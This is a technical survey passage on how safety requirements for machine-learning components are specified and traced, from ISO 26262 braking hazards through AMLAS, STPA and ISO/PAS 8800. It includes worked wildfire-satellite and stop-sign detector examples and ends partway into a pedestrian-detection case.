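# Safety requirements for machine-learning components: how they are set before training and traced through data, learning and deployment

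## Safety requirements, and what changes when a component is learned

A safety requirement states what a system must do, or must never do, to keep the risk of harm acceptable. Engineers write safety requirements for cars, aircraft, reactors, trains and ventilators, where a failure can injure or kill. No such system is free of risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and treats a system as safe once that risk is below what society tolerates for the use in question. The established methods for achieving this have a good record. Commercial jets in 2022 had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

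Those methods were developed for parts that people designed and programs that people wrote. Many newer systems contain an ML component, which consists of a trained machine-learning model that determines the component's behaviour and the processing the model needs. Engineers still have to specify what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, and then show that it does. The difficulty is easiest to see by comparison with a component for which the old chain of reasoning works.

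### One braking hazard, from the road to the code

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) is a worked example sponsored by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It takes ordinary hydraulic brakes with electronic antilock, traction and stability functions through the first phase of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Functional safety means protection against malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, so it does not cover problems such as worn tyres.

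The analysts began with hazard analysis, which looks for ways the system could cause harm. For each function, they asked what would happen if it failed, did too much or too little, or acted at the wrong time or without being requested. They also asked when each command from the brake control module would be dangerous. For example, the module can command an increase in hydraulic pressure to brake all the wheels. If it does so while the driver's foot is off the brake pedal and no other vehicle system has requested braking, the car slows down for no reason. The analysts listed nine hazards and named this one "unintended vehicle deceleration".

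ISO 26262 grades a hazard on three scales: the severity of the injuries (S1 to S3), the share of driving in which the hazard could matter (exposure, E1 to E4) and the difficulty of avoiding harm once it occurs (controllability, C1 to C3). A lookup table turns the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which depends only on the sum of the class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management.

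Becker and colleagues drew up 201 driving situations and assigned each hazard the worst rating it received in any of them. Unintended deceleration was rated ASIL D, which requires the maximum rating on all three scales. The ratings on these scales are judgements, and analysts can differ. For another hazard, unintended propulsion, one analyst rated a high-speed scenario C2 and another rated it C3, and they never agreed.

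The hazard leads to a system safety requirement, which ISO 26262 calls a safety goal. Here the goal is to prevent unintended vehicle deceleration under all vehicle operating conditions, to ASIL D. The study leaves the amount of deceleration that counts as unintended "to be determined", but notes that some manufacturers use a threshold such as 0.2 g. Allocation then assigns a requirement, or a share of it, to a particular component. The study derives 198 lower-level requirements and allocates 91 of them to the control module. One of these requires periodic checks on the braking control algorithm, including validity checks that prevent unintended braking commands. A related requirement is that, if the algorithm still fails, the system must switch off its electronic features, leave the driver the mechanical brake and show a red warning.

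The study stops there, before any software exists. A software team might next write: "With the pedal at rest and no valid request from another vehicle system, the module shall command no added pressure." A programmer would turn that into a conditional statement. A tester would then simulate a released pedal, no request and a corrupted internal value, and check that the commanded pressure stays at zero. To test this safety goal on the whole vehicle, Becker and colleagues propose two driving scenarios, each with its own set of simulated faults.

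Traceability is the ability to follow this chain in both directions. An auditor can start from the hazard and follow the chain through the safety goal, the module's requirement and the software requirement to the conditional statement and its test. If the chain breaks before that point, nobody has dealt with the hazard. The auditor can also start from the conditional statement and trace it back to find out why it is there. Code that cannot be traced back to a requirement may do something that nobody wants.

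### The V-model, assurance levels and the safety case

Engineers draw this process as a V. The left arm runs down from hazards and vehicle-level requirements to the design of single software units, the code sits at the bottom, and the right arm runs up from unit tests through integration tests to tests of the complete vehicle. Engineers use each level of tests to check the requirements or design at the opposite level. Reviewers also check each step down the left arm against the step above, because an error in a requirement is far easier to fix before anyone has built on it.

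The ASIL determines how strict all this has to be. Other industries have their own assurance levels. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 uses SIL 1 up to SIL 4, and aviation uses DAL A to E, where A is the most severe, the reverse of the ASIL order. For software, these levels set how rigorous development must be but do not set a permitted error rate. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count 83 software methods in ISO 26262, including inspections, coding rules and types of test, which the standard recommends more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. The assumption is that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level.

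A developer gathers the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. The safety case lists the hazards, the safety goals, how those goals were refined into requirements, and the results of verification and testing. The developer must also argue that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system or component is meant to work. The braking goal above applies under all operating conditions, so the ODD hardly matters to it. A camera-based driver-assistance system might have an ODD of motorways, daylight and good weather, and its safety case applies only within those conditions.

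### Training in place of programming

Suppose a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking to these brakes, using a camera and a model that recognises pedestrians. When the model detects a pedestrian ahead, the function requests braking. Becker and colleagues assumed that requests from other vehicle systems are correct, and excluded faulty ones from their study. So if the model misclassifies a shadow as a child, the car can stop in traffic even though the brake software works correctly. The study would not count this as unintended deceleration, because another vehicle system commanded it.

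A companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with harm of this kind, where a system works as designed but meets a situation beyond its abilities. In 2018, when the standard was still a draft, Salay and Czarnecki noted that it covered such limits at the level of hazards and vehicle tests but set no detailed requirements for software development.

The pedestrian model is trained by supervised learning. Developers collect images and label each with the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, until its outputs closely match the labels. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work into four stages. In data management, developers collect, clean and label data, add artificial examples where real ones are scarce or dangerous to obtain, and set aside separate data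 for verification. In model learning, they choose a type of model and a loss function, which measures the training error, and run the training. In model verification, they test the model on data not used in training. In model deployment, engineers put the model into the system, then monitor and update it.

The stages form loops, because developers return to the learning stage or the data stage when a model fails verification, and they can use inputs from operation in the next round of training. The word "validation" causes confusion between the two professions because ML developers use it for frequent checks during training to tune the algorithm, while safety engineers use it for an independent judgement on whether the finished system meets its users' needs.

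Verification produces counts. Take 10,000 camera images, 200 of which contain a pedestrian (the numbers are invented):

| | Pedestrian in the image | No pedestrian in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a pedestrian | 180 true positives | 60 false positives |
| Model reports none | 20 false negatives | 9,740 true negatives |

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the model finds (180 of 200, or 90%). Precision is the share of its reports that are right (180 of 240, or 75%). Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right (9,920 of 10,000, or 99.2%). Accuracy is nearly useless here because a model that never reported a pedestrian would score 98%.

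Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, warn that high recall does not translate directly into safe operation. Recall accounts for false negatives, which can mean that a car fails to brake, but not for false positives, which cause needless stops that are also dangerous. It also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. Suppose a model misses the person in 20 of 200 images, which gives it 90% recall. The misses could be single images from twenty different encounters, each followed a fraction of a second later by an image in which the model detects the person. With the same recall, they could also be twenty consecutive images of one man crossing an unlit road.

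### Which links break

The first change is in the requirement itself. "Pedestrian" has no complete definition that a programmer can use, as "pedal at rest" does. People recognise pedestrians from examples, and a definition based on two legs, two arms and an upright posture leaves out somebody in a wheelchair. This is usually why developers choose machine learning. The labels then have to serve as the definition, but labellers are inconsistent. In an experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81% of their own earlier labels.

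Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot substitute for the missing specification, even though it records thousands of right answers. A specification covers every input of a certain kind, perhaps infinitely many, while a training set covers only the inputs it contains. Those inputs are not guaranteed to be representative, and dangerous cases tend to be rare.

Learning damages the trace between requirement and implementation in a different way. A reviewer can read the conditional statement in the brake software and check whether it implements its requirement. In a neural network, there may be no group of weights that handles people in dark clothing, and if there is, nobody can find it by reading them. Inspection and walkthrough, the two simplest verification methods, therefore can't be used to check the weights against the requirement. Tracing backward from the implementation is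 equally difficult, because an engineer asked why a particular weight has its value can only answer that training produced it.

The last break is in structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, such as the share of its statements or branches. A branch that no test reaches points to a missing test or an unwanted function. In a typical neural network, one image is enough to run practically every statement, because the network applies the same arithmetic to every input and only the numbers differ. Full coverage therefore takes almost no effort and shows almost nothing. Researchers have proposed replacements, such as counting how many of the network's units the tests activate. These measure something about the network, but a tester can't trace a unit to a requirement as they could a branch.

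### ISO 26262 clause by clause, in 2018

Salay and Czarnecki checked whether each requirement in Part 6 of the old standard, which covers software, could still apply to a component made by supervised learning. They assumed that such components sit inside a conventionally designed system, and excluded "end-to-end" designs in which one network turns camera images directly into steering. Their verdicts were roughly as follows.

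| Subject of the requirement | Verdict for ML components |
|---|---|
| Detecting and handling errors through the architecture | Carries over, though some methods need at least a partial specification |
| Testing in conditions close to the real target | Carries over and matters more, since training can fit quirks of the training environment |
| Specifying software safety requirements | Adapted: the strongest partial specification available, plus requirements on the data set |
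| Verifying those requirements | Adapted: they must also cover the range of possible inputs adequately |
| Structural coverage | Adapted: same intent, other measures |
| Coding guidelines and source-code design principles | Mostly inapplicable |
| Data, choice of model and features, training, validation, reasons behind test results | Added |

The proposal adds twelve new requirements. The first is that developers must assess at the start whether the job needs machine learning, and must program the component if programming is sufficient. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" justifies machine learning, but "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" does not, because a suitable mix of radar, lidar and signal processing can meet it. Where the car only has to avoid hitting things, the obstacle requirement is the stricter of the two and can replace the other. Another new requirement is to analyze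 why the model passed or failed each test, because a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason may fail when conditions such as the weather change.

They also calculated what fraction of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 stays usable when a component lacks a specification or a readable model, giving double weight to the highly recommended methods. Without a specification, but with a model that people can read, the weighted fraction is 50% for verification and 52% for testing. With a specification but an unreadable model, it is 26% for verification and 97% for testing. A deep network that looks for pedestrians has neither a specification nor a readable model, so these figures are upper bounds for it. The scores don't measure how many faults each method would catch, but it is hard to dispute that losing either one leaves fewer usable methods.

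A less obvious conflict may matter more in practice. ISO 26262 treats hardware and software failures differently. Hardware wears out at random, so the standard accepts a very low failure rate. A software error on a known input is a mistake that someone can correct, so every failed test is serious, whatever the ASIL. But ML components routinely fail some of their tests. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that the acceptable error rate must depend on the safety requirement and its ASIL, and that the architecture must handle the errors that training cannot remove. Setting a numerical rate for a particular model is hard.

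### The diagnosis in 2025

Seven years later both obstacles remained. The National Academies committee found that nobody knows how to specify formally that an image contains a car, and that formal proofs about networks cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large models. Verification therefore has to rely on testing. The committee also found that current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. It describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. The system would have passed testing if the test images had the same link between animal and background.

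Some of the usual remedies have the same problem. A car that may drive only in good weather needs a way to detect the weather, and if it uses another trained model for this, that model also makes errors. The same goes for novelty detectors, which should raise an alarm when an input resembles nothing in the training data. Developers can test a detector only on novelties they have thought of, and once they have collected examples of a new object, they will usually want to train on them, after which the object is no longer new. The committee concedes that no one can check before deployment whether the known novelties resemble future ones.

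The committee proposes changing the V-model. Designers would first divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a crosswalk or a merge onto an expressway. They would then state how much training data each ML component needs for each scenario and how that data must vary. Error rates could then be lower where errors would do more harm. For verification, a separate team would write its own data requirements and collect its own data. If several independent teams arrive at similar requirements, the committee takes this as a sign that the requirements are sound. This is sensible, though teams with the same training and textbooks may well omit the same requirements.

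The committee also states that the specification for each learning component "is a set of training examples", which nearly contradicts the 2018 assessment. The disagreement is slightly smaller than it appears, because the committee admits that such a specification is always incomplete and that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that the right response to an input between two training examples should lie between the right responses to those examples. Salay and Czarnecki also put data requirements alongside their partial specifications. But they do not accept examples as a substitute for a statement about all inputs, while the committee sees no other way to specify the component.

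Developers currently approach the problem in four ways. They can derive measurable requirements for the model from the system's safety requirements before training starts, as in the AMLAS method. They can treat the data set as the detailed specification and set requirements on its contents. They can formally specify the parts of the behaviour that can be defined and leave the rest to learning. Finally, they can base their confidence on a controlled learning process, known in aviation as learning assurance, or on an evaluation of the finished model.

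## Deriving model requirements before training

The most direct way to preserve the old chain from hazard to test is to extend it to the model. Before anyone trains a model, engineers establish what the system must do to be safe, work out what the learned component must do as a result, and express this as limits that a developer can measure. Researchers at the University of York have developed this approach in detail, and ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI in road vehicles, takes a similar one.

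The York method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), responds to ML developers' habit of leaving requirements implicit in the data, which saves them from writing a specification. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) object that accidents are rare, and that developers must still show, against concrete requirements, that the system controls the risk of them. They add that a human driver or doctor uses judgement to fill gaps in instructions, so when a model takes over the task, somebody has to make those judgements at the design stage and write them down. They call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify a "semantic gap", and accept that a complete set of requirements for an open environment is very hard to write.

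AMLAS has six stages. Safety engineers define the component's role and the safety requirements it has to meet (stage 1), then translate these into ML safety requirements (stage 2). The team derives data requirements from them and gathers the data (stage 3), trains candidate models and selects one (stage 4), tests it on independently prepared data (stage 5), and integrates it into the system and tests it again there (stage 6). Each stage also produces a section of the safety case, which the engineers write by filling in a template. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The team can return to earlier stages if, for example, the model fails the stage 5 tests in fog, and may then collect more foggy images or change the requirement.

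*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a journal paper that presents the method with the same six stages. It mainly covers conventional models such as image classifiers, not large language models.

### How a requirement reaches the component

AMLAS starts from system safety requirements but does not explain how to find them. A companion method, SACE, covers that step for autonomous systems. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask engineers to define where the system will operate and look for hazardous scenarios there. The engineers then write a "safe operating concept", whose requirements describe behaviour that an outside observer could see. For example, an autonomous car must stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to react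 if that vehicle brakes suddenly. This requirement applies to the whole car, not to specific components such as the brakes or cameras. To calculate the required distance at each speed, engineers must make, record and validate assumptions about road friction and how hard both vehicles can brake.

Engineers then pass the requirements down through the design in tiers. In one example, the car is divided into sensing, control and actuation; control into perception, decision and planning; and perception into localisation, detection and prediction. At each tier, engineers propose a design, divide the requirements from the tier above among its parts, and check that those requirements will hold if every part meets its share. SACE calls for an explanation of why the lower requirements are sufficient, in addition to a recorded link between requirements, which does not show this by itself. Other authors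 call this explanation a satisfaction argument.

Requirements can also change because of a component's limits. If a manufacturer buys a sensor that cannot meet its requirement, the engineers must change the design, perhaps by adding another component, and allocate the requirements again. AMLAS applies once a requirement has been allocated to a component that uses machine learning.

### Stage 1: what the component must do

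The inputs to the first stage are the system safety requirements and descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the component. The main output is a list of safety requirements allocated to the component. These do not yet mention machine learning and could also apply to a conventional program. In the AMLAS example, an object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away.

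The architecture affects how demanding the allocated requirement has to be. If a radar that uses no machine learning also detects obstacles, the camera model's requirement can be less demanding. Human supervision can have the same effect, so a cancer-screening model may need to find fewer tumours on its own if a clinician examines every scan independently. But a clinician who sees the model's answer may simply accept it (automation bias), so engineers have to consider how carefully people will check in practice. The system requirements must also state how much risk is acceptable. AMLAS suggests basing this on the performance of an existing system, on published standards, or on the views of experts and users.

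The argument from this stage opens the component's safety case. Its top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment. The argument explicitly assumes that the system safety process identified the right requirements, which the safety case for the whole system must justify. A component can therefore have a flawless AMLAS argument and still be built to the wrong requirement.

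### Finding out how the component could cause harm

To write these requirements, engineers need to know which failures of the component could hurt somebody. For early designs, SACE suggests HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which analysts apply a fixed set of guidewords to each part of the design to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. For a perception component, "more" might mean that it reports two objects where there is one, "part of" that it detects only a section of an object, and "other than" that it assigns the wrong class. For autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" (wrong information that looks believable).

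Once engineers have chosen specific components, they can use failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the consequences of each component's known failures. Fault trees work backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. Such analysis could reveal that the cameras on a passenger shuttle work badly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle might drive too close to the footpath.

Another option is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when no part has broken. *RL-STPA* (2026) lists five steps, illustrated here with the emergency braking function from the previous section. First, the analysts name the losses to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death, and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, in which the braking function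 commands the brakes and the camera model supplies feedback. Third, they identify unsafe control actions, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, braking on a clear road, braking too late or releasing the brakes too soon. Fourth, they look for the causes of these actions. For example, the model might lose a man for half a second as he passes behind a signpost, and the function might then release the brakes. Finally, they derive requirements. Either the model must keep detecting people who are partly hidden, or the function must hold the brakes for some time after the last detection. The second solution adds no requirement for the model, which is a good reason to do the analysis before allocating requirements.

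STPA takes a lot of expert labour, and according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), engineers mainly use it where losses are severe, as in aviation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys earlier applications and finds that all of them treated an entire component as the smallest unit in the control diagram. An analysis at that level can show that late detection is dangerous, but not what in the data or training would cause the delay. The survey proposes an extension, DeepSTPA. AMLAS addresses the problem partly by requiring a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs. If the analysis finds a new failure mode, engineers report it to the system safety process, which may have to reassess the hazard.

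UDT's conference summary *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) describes how Rajiv Murali of Thales uses AMLAS with two hazard analyses for naval camera systems. STPA covers malfunctions, and the ISO 21448 approach covers use in unsuitable environments.

How closely a component's safety requirements match the system's depends on what the component does. A detector only supplies information, so engineers must work out how its errors affect the car's behaviour. A component trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards, chooses actions itself. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), an adaptation of AMLAS, therefore treats such a component's safety requirements as overlapping with those of the system.

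### Stage 2: requirements that a developer can test

The second stage derives the ML safety requirements from the allocated requirements and the system and environment descriptions. These ML safety requirements must define the "correct position" of a pedestrian in terms that a developer can measure on the model's output. A detector draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object, so the AMLAS example requires every box to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

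General measures of quality are not enough, because errors that count equally in a score may not be equally dangerous. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph. Hawkins and colleagues also warn against relying on one measure, and expect engineers to choose an acceptable balance between misses and false alarms.

AMLAS always calls for both performance and robustness requirements. A performance requirement sets how well the model must do its task. For example, a model might have to place a feature within 5 pixels of its actual position, or detect whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Accuracy is a poor measure, however, when few images contain a person.

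A robustness requirement sets the conditions under which that performance must hold, such as the full range of lighting during operation or any pose a person might take. AMLAS defines robustness as good performance on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble them. The training data do not exist yet at this stage, so engineers list the ways inputs can vary. For example, they consider differences in patients' ethnicity, the effects of weather and sensor limits on images, and the known weaknesses of each technology.

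Engineers then validate the ML safety requirements by checking them against the intent of the allocated requirements. Usually domain experts review the documents, or engineers run a simulation. The simulation doesn't need a trained model. Engineers can use a stand-in that meets the ML safety requirements but makes as many errors as they permit, and observe how the system behaves in a set of operational scenarios. If the simulated car hits somebody although the stand-in meets every requirement, the requirements are insufficient. The result also depends on the pattern of errors, so a simulation with only scattered misses, and no long runs of them, can make the requirements look sufficient when they aren't.

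In the argument from this stage, the validation results support the claim that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated requirements. The separate claim that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements needs evidence from later stages. The engineers must also record any allocated requirement that they could not fully translate. For example, a deadline for the component's response depends on the hardware, so testing the model alone cannot verify it.

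### A satellite that reports wildfires

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a component that detects fires from orbit. It describes the result as the first fully developed safety case for an ML component. The satellite company Craft Prospect explains in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that the mission existed only in simulation. Eight small satellites would each carry a camera and a neural network that marks burning areas in the images. Each satellite could then send the ground station a 5-kilobyte alert before the 20-megabyte image.

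The system safety process identified two hazards. The emergency services could miss a fire, or an alert could send them to a fire that does not exist. A false alarm can take crews away from a real fire, and frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the system or turn it off. The process produced four system safety requirements, and the team made the ML component partly responsible for meeting three of them.

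| System safety requirement | Resulting requirement on the ML component | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Locate an active wildfire within 200 m of its true location | Every point marked as fire lies less than 6 pixels outside the real fire | 6 pixels correspond to 180 m |
| Inform emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None | Depends on satellite revisit times and communication |
| Identify 95% of active wildfires that the instrument captures | Detect 95% of real fires that meet an accepted threshold for satellite data | FIRMS, the existing NASA service, misses 5% |
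| Give no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month | Report a fire where there is none at most 52 times a month | FIRMS average for the United States |

A fourth ML requirement, for robustness, is that the component must meet the first three across listed classes of land, fire size, fire intensity, cloud cover, time of day and season. The team excluded desert, sea, night, low-intensity fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. The remaining classes give 1,800 combinations.

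Leaving the three-hour limit to the constellation is reasonable. With the satellites that supply FIRMS, a warning can take about 51 hours in the worst case, and better image recognition would not bring a satellite overhead sooner. But the model's miss rate also affects the delay, because a fire missed on one pass cannot trigger a warning until a later one.

The location requirement translates well into a limit of six pixels for the model. The conversion assumes pixels 30 metres across, so the limit equals 180 metres and leaves 20 metres for other errors, such as inaccurate pointing of the satellite. However, the planned instrument has a finest resolution of 10 metres. At that resolution six pixels would be only 60 metres, so the mistaken pixel size would make the requirement stricter than necessary.

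The detection requirement is weaker. The whole service must identify 95% of the fires that the instrument captures, and the model has the same 95% target. The model's misses could therefore use up the entire allowance, leaving none for alerts lost on the way to the ground. The model's requirement also applies only to fires above the threshold, while the system requirement covers all active wildfires. A model could meet its own requirement and still leave the service short of 95%. Under AMLAS, the team would have to pass any such difference back to the system safety process.

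The false-alarm limit is the least convincing requirement. FIRMS reports about 5,000 fires a month across the United States, of which about 52 are false. The team applied this national count of false alarms to Oregon, which has under 3% of the country's area, so they would be far more concentrated there. The requirement also does not specify whether the limit applies to all eight satellites together or to each one, which would allow 416 false alarms a month in total.

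These are serious defects for a published example, but they also support the York group's position. Anyone can find them by reading a few pages, because the team wrote down each requirement and the reason for it. If the requirements had been only implicit in a collection of satellite images, a reviewer could hardly have noticed that the false-alarm rate came from the wrong area.

### Stop signs under ISO/PAS 8800

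ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the two car standards from the previous section, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, but a pre-processing step that uses no AI remains under ISO 26262 even when it is part of the AI system.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended sources for what the specification calls "AI safety requirements". These sources include the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of its possible inputs, the safety properties it should have, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation.

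*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through one example for BSI, the British standards body. Under ISO/PAS 8800, every refined requirement must trace to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or the cause of a known weakness. The developer must justify the refined requirements as adequate. If the AI system falls short of a requirement, or meets it for only some inputs, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle.

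In Hawkins's example of a camera-based stop-sign detector, vehicle engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They use the number of signs a car passes in that distance to convert this limit into an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera captures each sign in many frames, they also work out how many detections the decision software needs. The first safety requirement is that the component must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. Hawkins gives no figures for the intermediate steps.

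The 80-metre detection distance depends on the car's speed and brakes. In an invented example, a car at 60 km/h travels about 17 metres during one second of detection and decision, then needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 2.5 metres per second squared. The total of about 72 metres is within the 80 metres. At 70 km/h the total is 95 metres, so a car that detects a sign at 80 metres cannot stop gently in time. The requirement therefore holds only below some maximum speed, which has to appear in the ODD.

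The second safety requirement limits false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Hawkins writes that where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that false detections must stay below 1%, or that they may reach 99%. Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example, clearly require less than 1%. Even that limit is loose for a video camera, because at 30 frames a second it permits a false stop sign about every three seconds. The car is therefore safe only if its decision software waits for several detections before braking. The third requirement is for the component to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

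Hawkins sets an ML safety requirement that mean average precision must be at least 0.90. This measure combines precision, recall and the overlap between detected and true boxes. A detector gives each detection a confidence score. Lowering the score at which a detection counts increases recall but usually reduces precision, and average precision summarises this trade-off over all possible settings. A detection is correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union, the measure of overlap, is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Mean average precision is the mean of average precision over the object classes.

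A robustness requirement then applies the same 0.90 at specified levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. These levels give 1,728 combinations, not all of which can occur.

A detector can meet the combined measure without meeting all three requirements behind it. For example, a detector that finds 92% of stop signs with no false detections, and never finds the other 8%, has an average precision of 0.92. That passes, but the detector misses more than the permitted 5%. Hawkins acknowledges that the threshold needs justifying, and proposes using distances calculated from the images to show that an overlap which violates the threshold also violates the 1.2-metre limit. Paterson and colleagues propose the same check. This would show that the threshold is not needlessly strict, but the safety case needs the converse, that every overlap which passes also puts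 the sign within 1.2 metres.

The use case covers one pass through the process, and Hawkins expects a real project to need many passes. In tests with artificial haze, the selected model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If the road has thicker fog than the model can handle, the developers can improve the model or the data. They can also ask the vehicle team to renegotiate the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog.

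### What to produce and how to write it

Shahbeigi and Hawkins find a significant gap in AMLAS and SACE. The two methods establish what engineers have to demonstrate, but give no detailed guidance on how to write a clear ML safety requirement, judge whether it is good enough or demonstrate its traceability. Hawkins co-wrote both methods, so the criticism is not hostile. The worked examples support the finding by showing that a team can produce every document AMLAS calls for and still write a false-alarm limit with two meanings.

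A related problem is that each method relies on an acceptable level of risk set elsewhere. AMLAS takes it from the system safety process. SACE covers much of that process but assumes a definition of "sufficiently safe", which does not exist for autonomous cars. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation that offered three standards, none of which won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into testable error rates for the AI component. Engineers have not done this for cars that drive themselves under some conditions and hand control back to the driver in others.

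*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) offers a partial answer by proposing a fixed form for AMLAS requirements, in which each performance requirement specifies a bounded set of operating conditions where it must hold. A requirement to detect pedestrians would then apply separately to, say, light rain in daylight, and a tester could check just those conditions. This would settle whether the wildfire model must find 95% of fires in every class of conditions or only on average, which the wildfire requirements leave open.

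*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) attempts to derive a model's numerical performance requirements from the system's safety objectives. It notes that the survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins does not explain how to do this.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour satisfaction arguments, which would link a performance measure to particular data requirements and operating scenarios and explain why meeting them is enough. They concede that practical methods for this are still at an early stage. Such an argument cannot supply a missing risk target, but writing one would probably have exposed the reversed check in the stop-sign example, because an engineer would have had to state, "If the overlap passes the threshold, the sign is within 1.2 metres of its reported position," and then look for evidence of that claim.

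## Using the data set as the detailed specification

The York group regards requirements that exist only in the data as a gap to fill. Other engineers treat the labelled examples as the most detailed level of the specification, because in supervised learning the examples determine the model's behaviour in far more detail than any document does. The data then need their own requirements, reviews and tests.

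*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) makes the fullest case for using the data set as the detailed specification. It is a white paper from a French working group whose members include Airbus, Renault and the railway operator SNCF. The group starts with the word "pedestrian", which has no complete definition, and finds that a dictionary only leads from one word to another, never to anything a program could measure. A collection of images in which people have marked the pedestrians ends this chain of definitions. The group concludes that data can complete a written specification, that in some cases data are the only way to specify the function, and that the data set "must be considered as a part of the system specification". The data set must therefore meet the same standards as any other part, such as correctness, completeness and consistency.

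The white paper adds that the model's structure and parameters could also count as detailed requirements. This works for the engineer who transfers a trained model to the car's computer and has to reproduce its weights exactly. But these requirements can't be used to check the training, because they are taken from the trained model itself, which therefore always meets them.

Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, repeat the claim about data almost word for word and add a rule for applying it. Every requirement allocated to the ML component should be covered by a model requirement, a data requirement or both. The model and data requirements should be consistent with each other, and engineers should be able to verify each data requirement.

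The rule ensures that no allocated requirement gets lost, but it is too permissive. Suppose the component must detect wheelchair users, and the engineers cover this only with a data requirement for 5,000 images of them. The model could train on all 5,000 and still miss most wheelchair users on the road without violating the data requirement. Any requirement about behaviour therefore needs a model requirement, even if it also has a data requirement.

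The York researchers accept part of this view. Ashmore and colleagues write that data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model", and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the functional requirements of an ML component as captured in its training data. But Hawkins and colleagues state in AMLAS that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements, and in their argument they claim only that the data make such a model possible.

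### Fourteen data requirements for one crossing

The most detailed example is *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at Bosch and York. The safety requirement is that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. For the object detector, this becomes the 50-metre requirement used as an example in AMLAS. The detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in five, and must place each one within 50 centimetres of their true position. The ODD is UK roads in daylight and variable weather.

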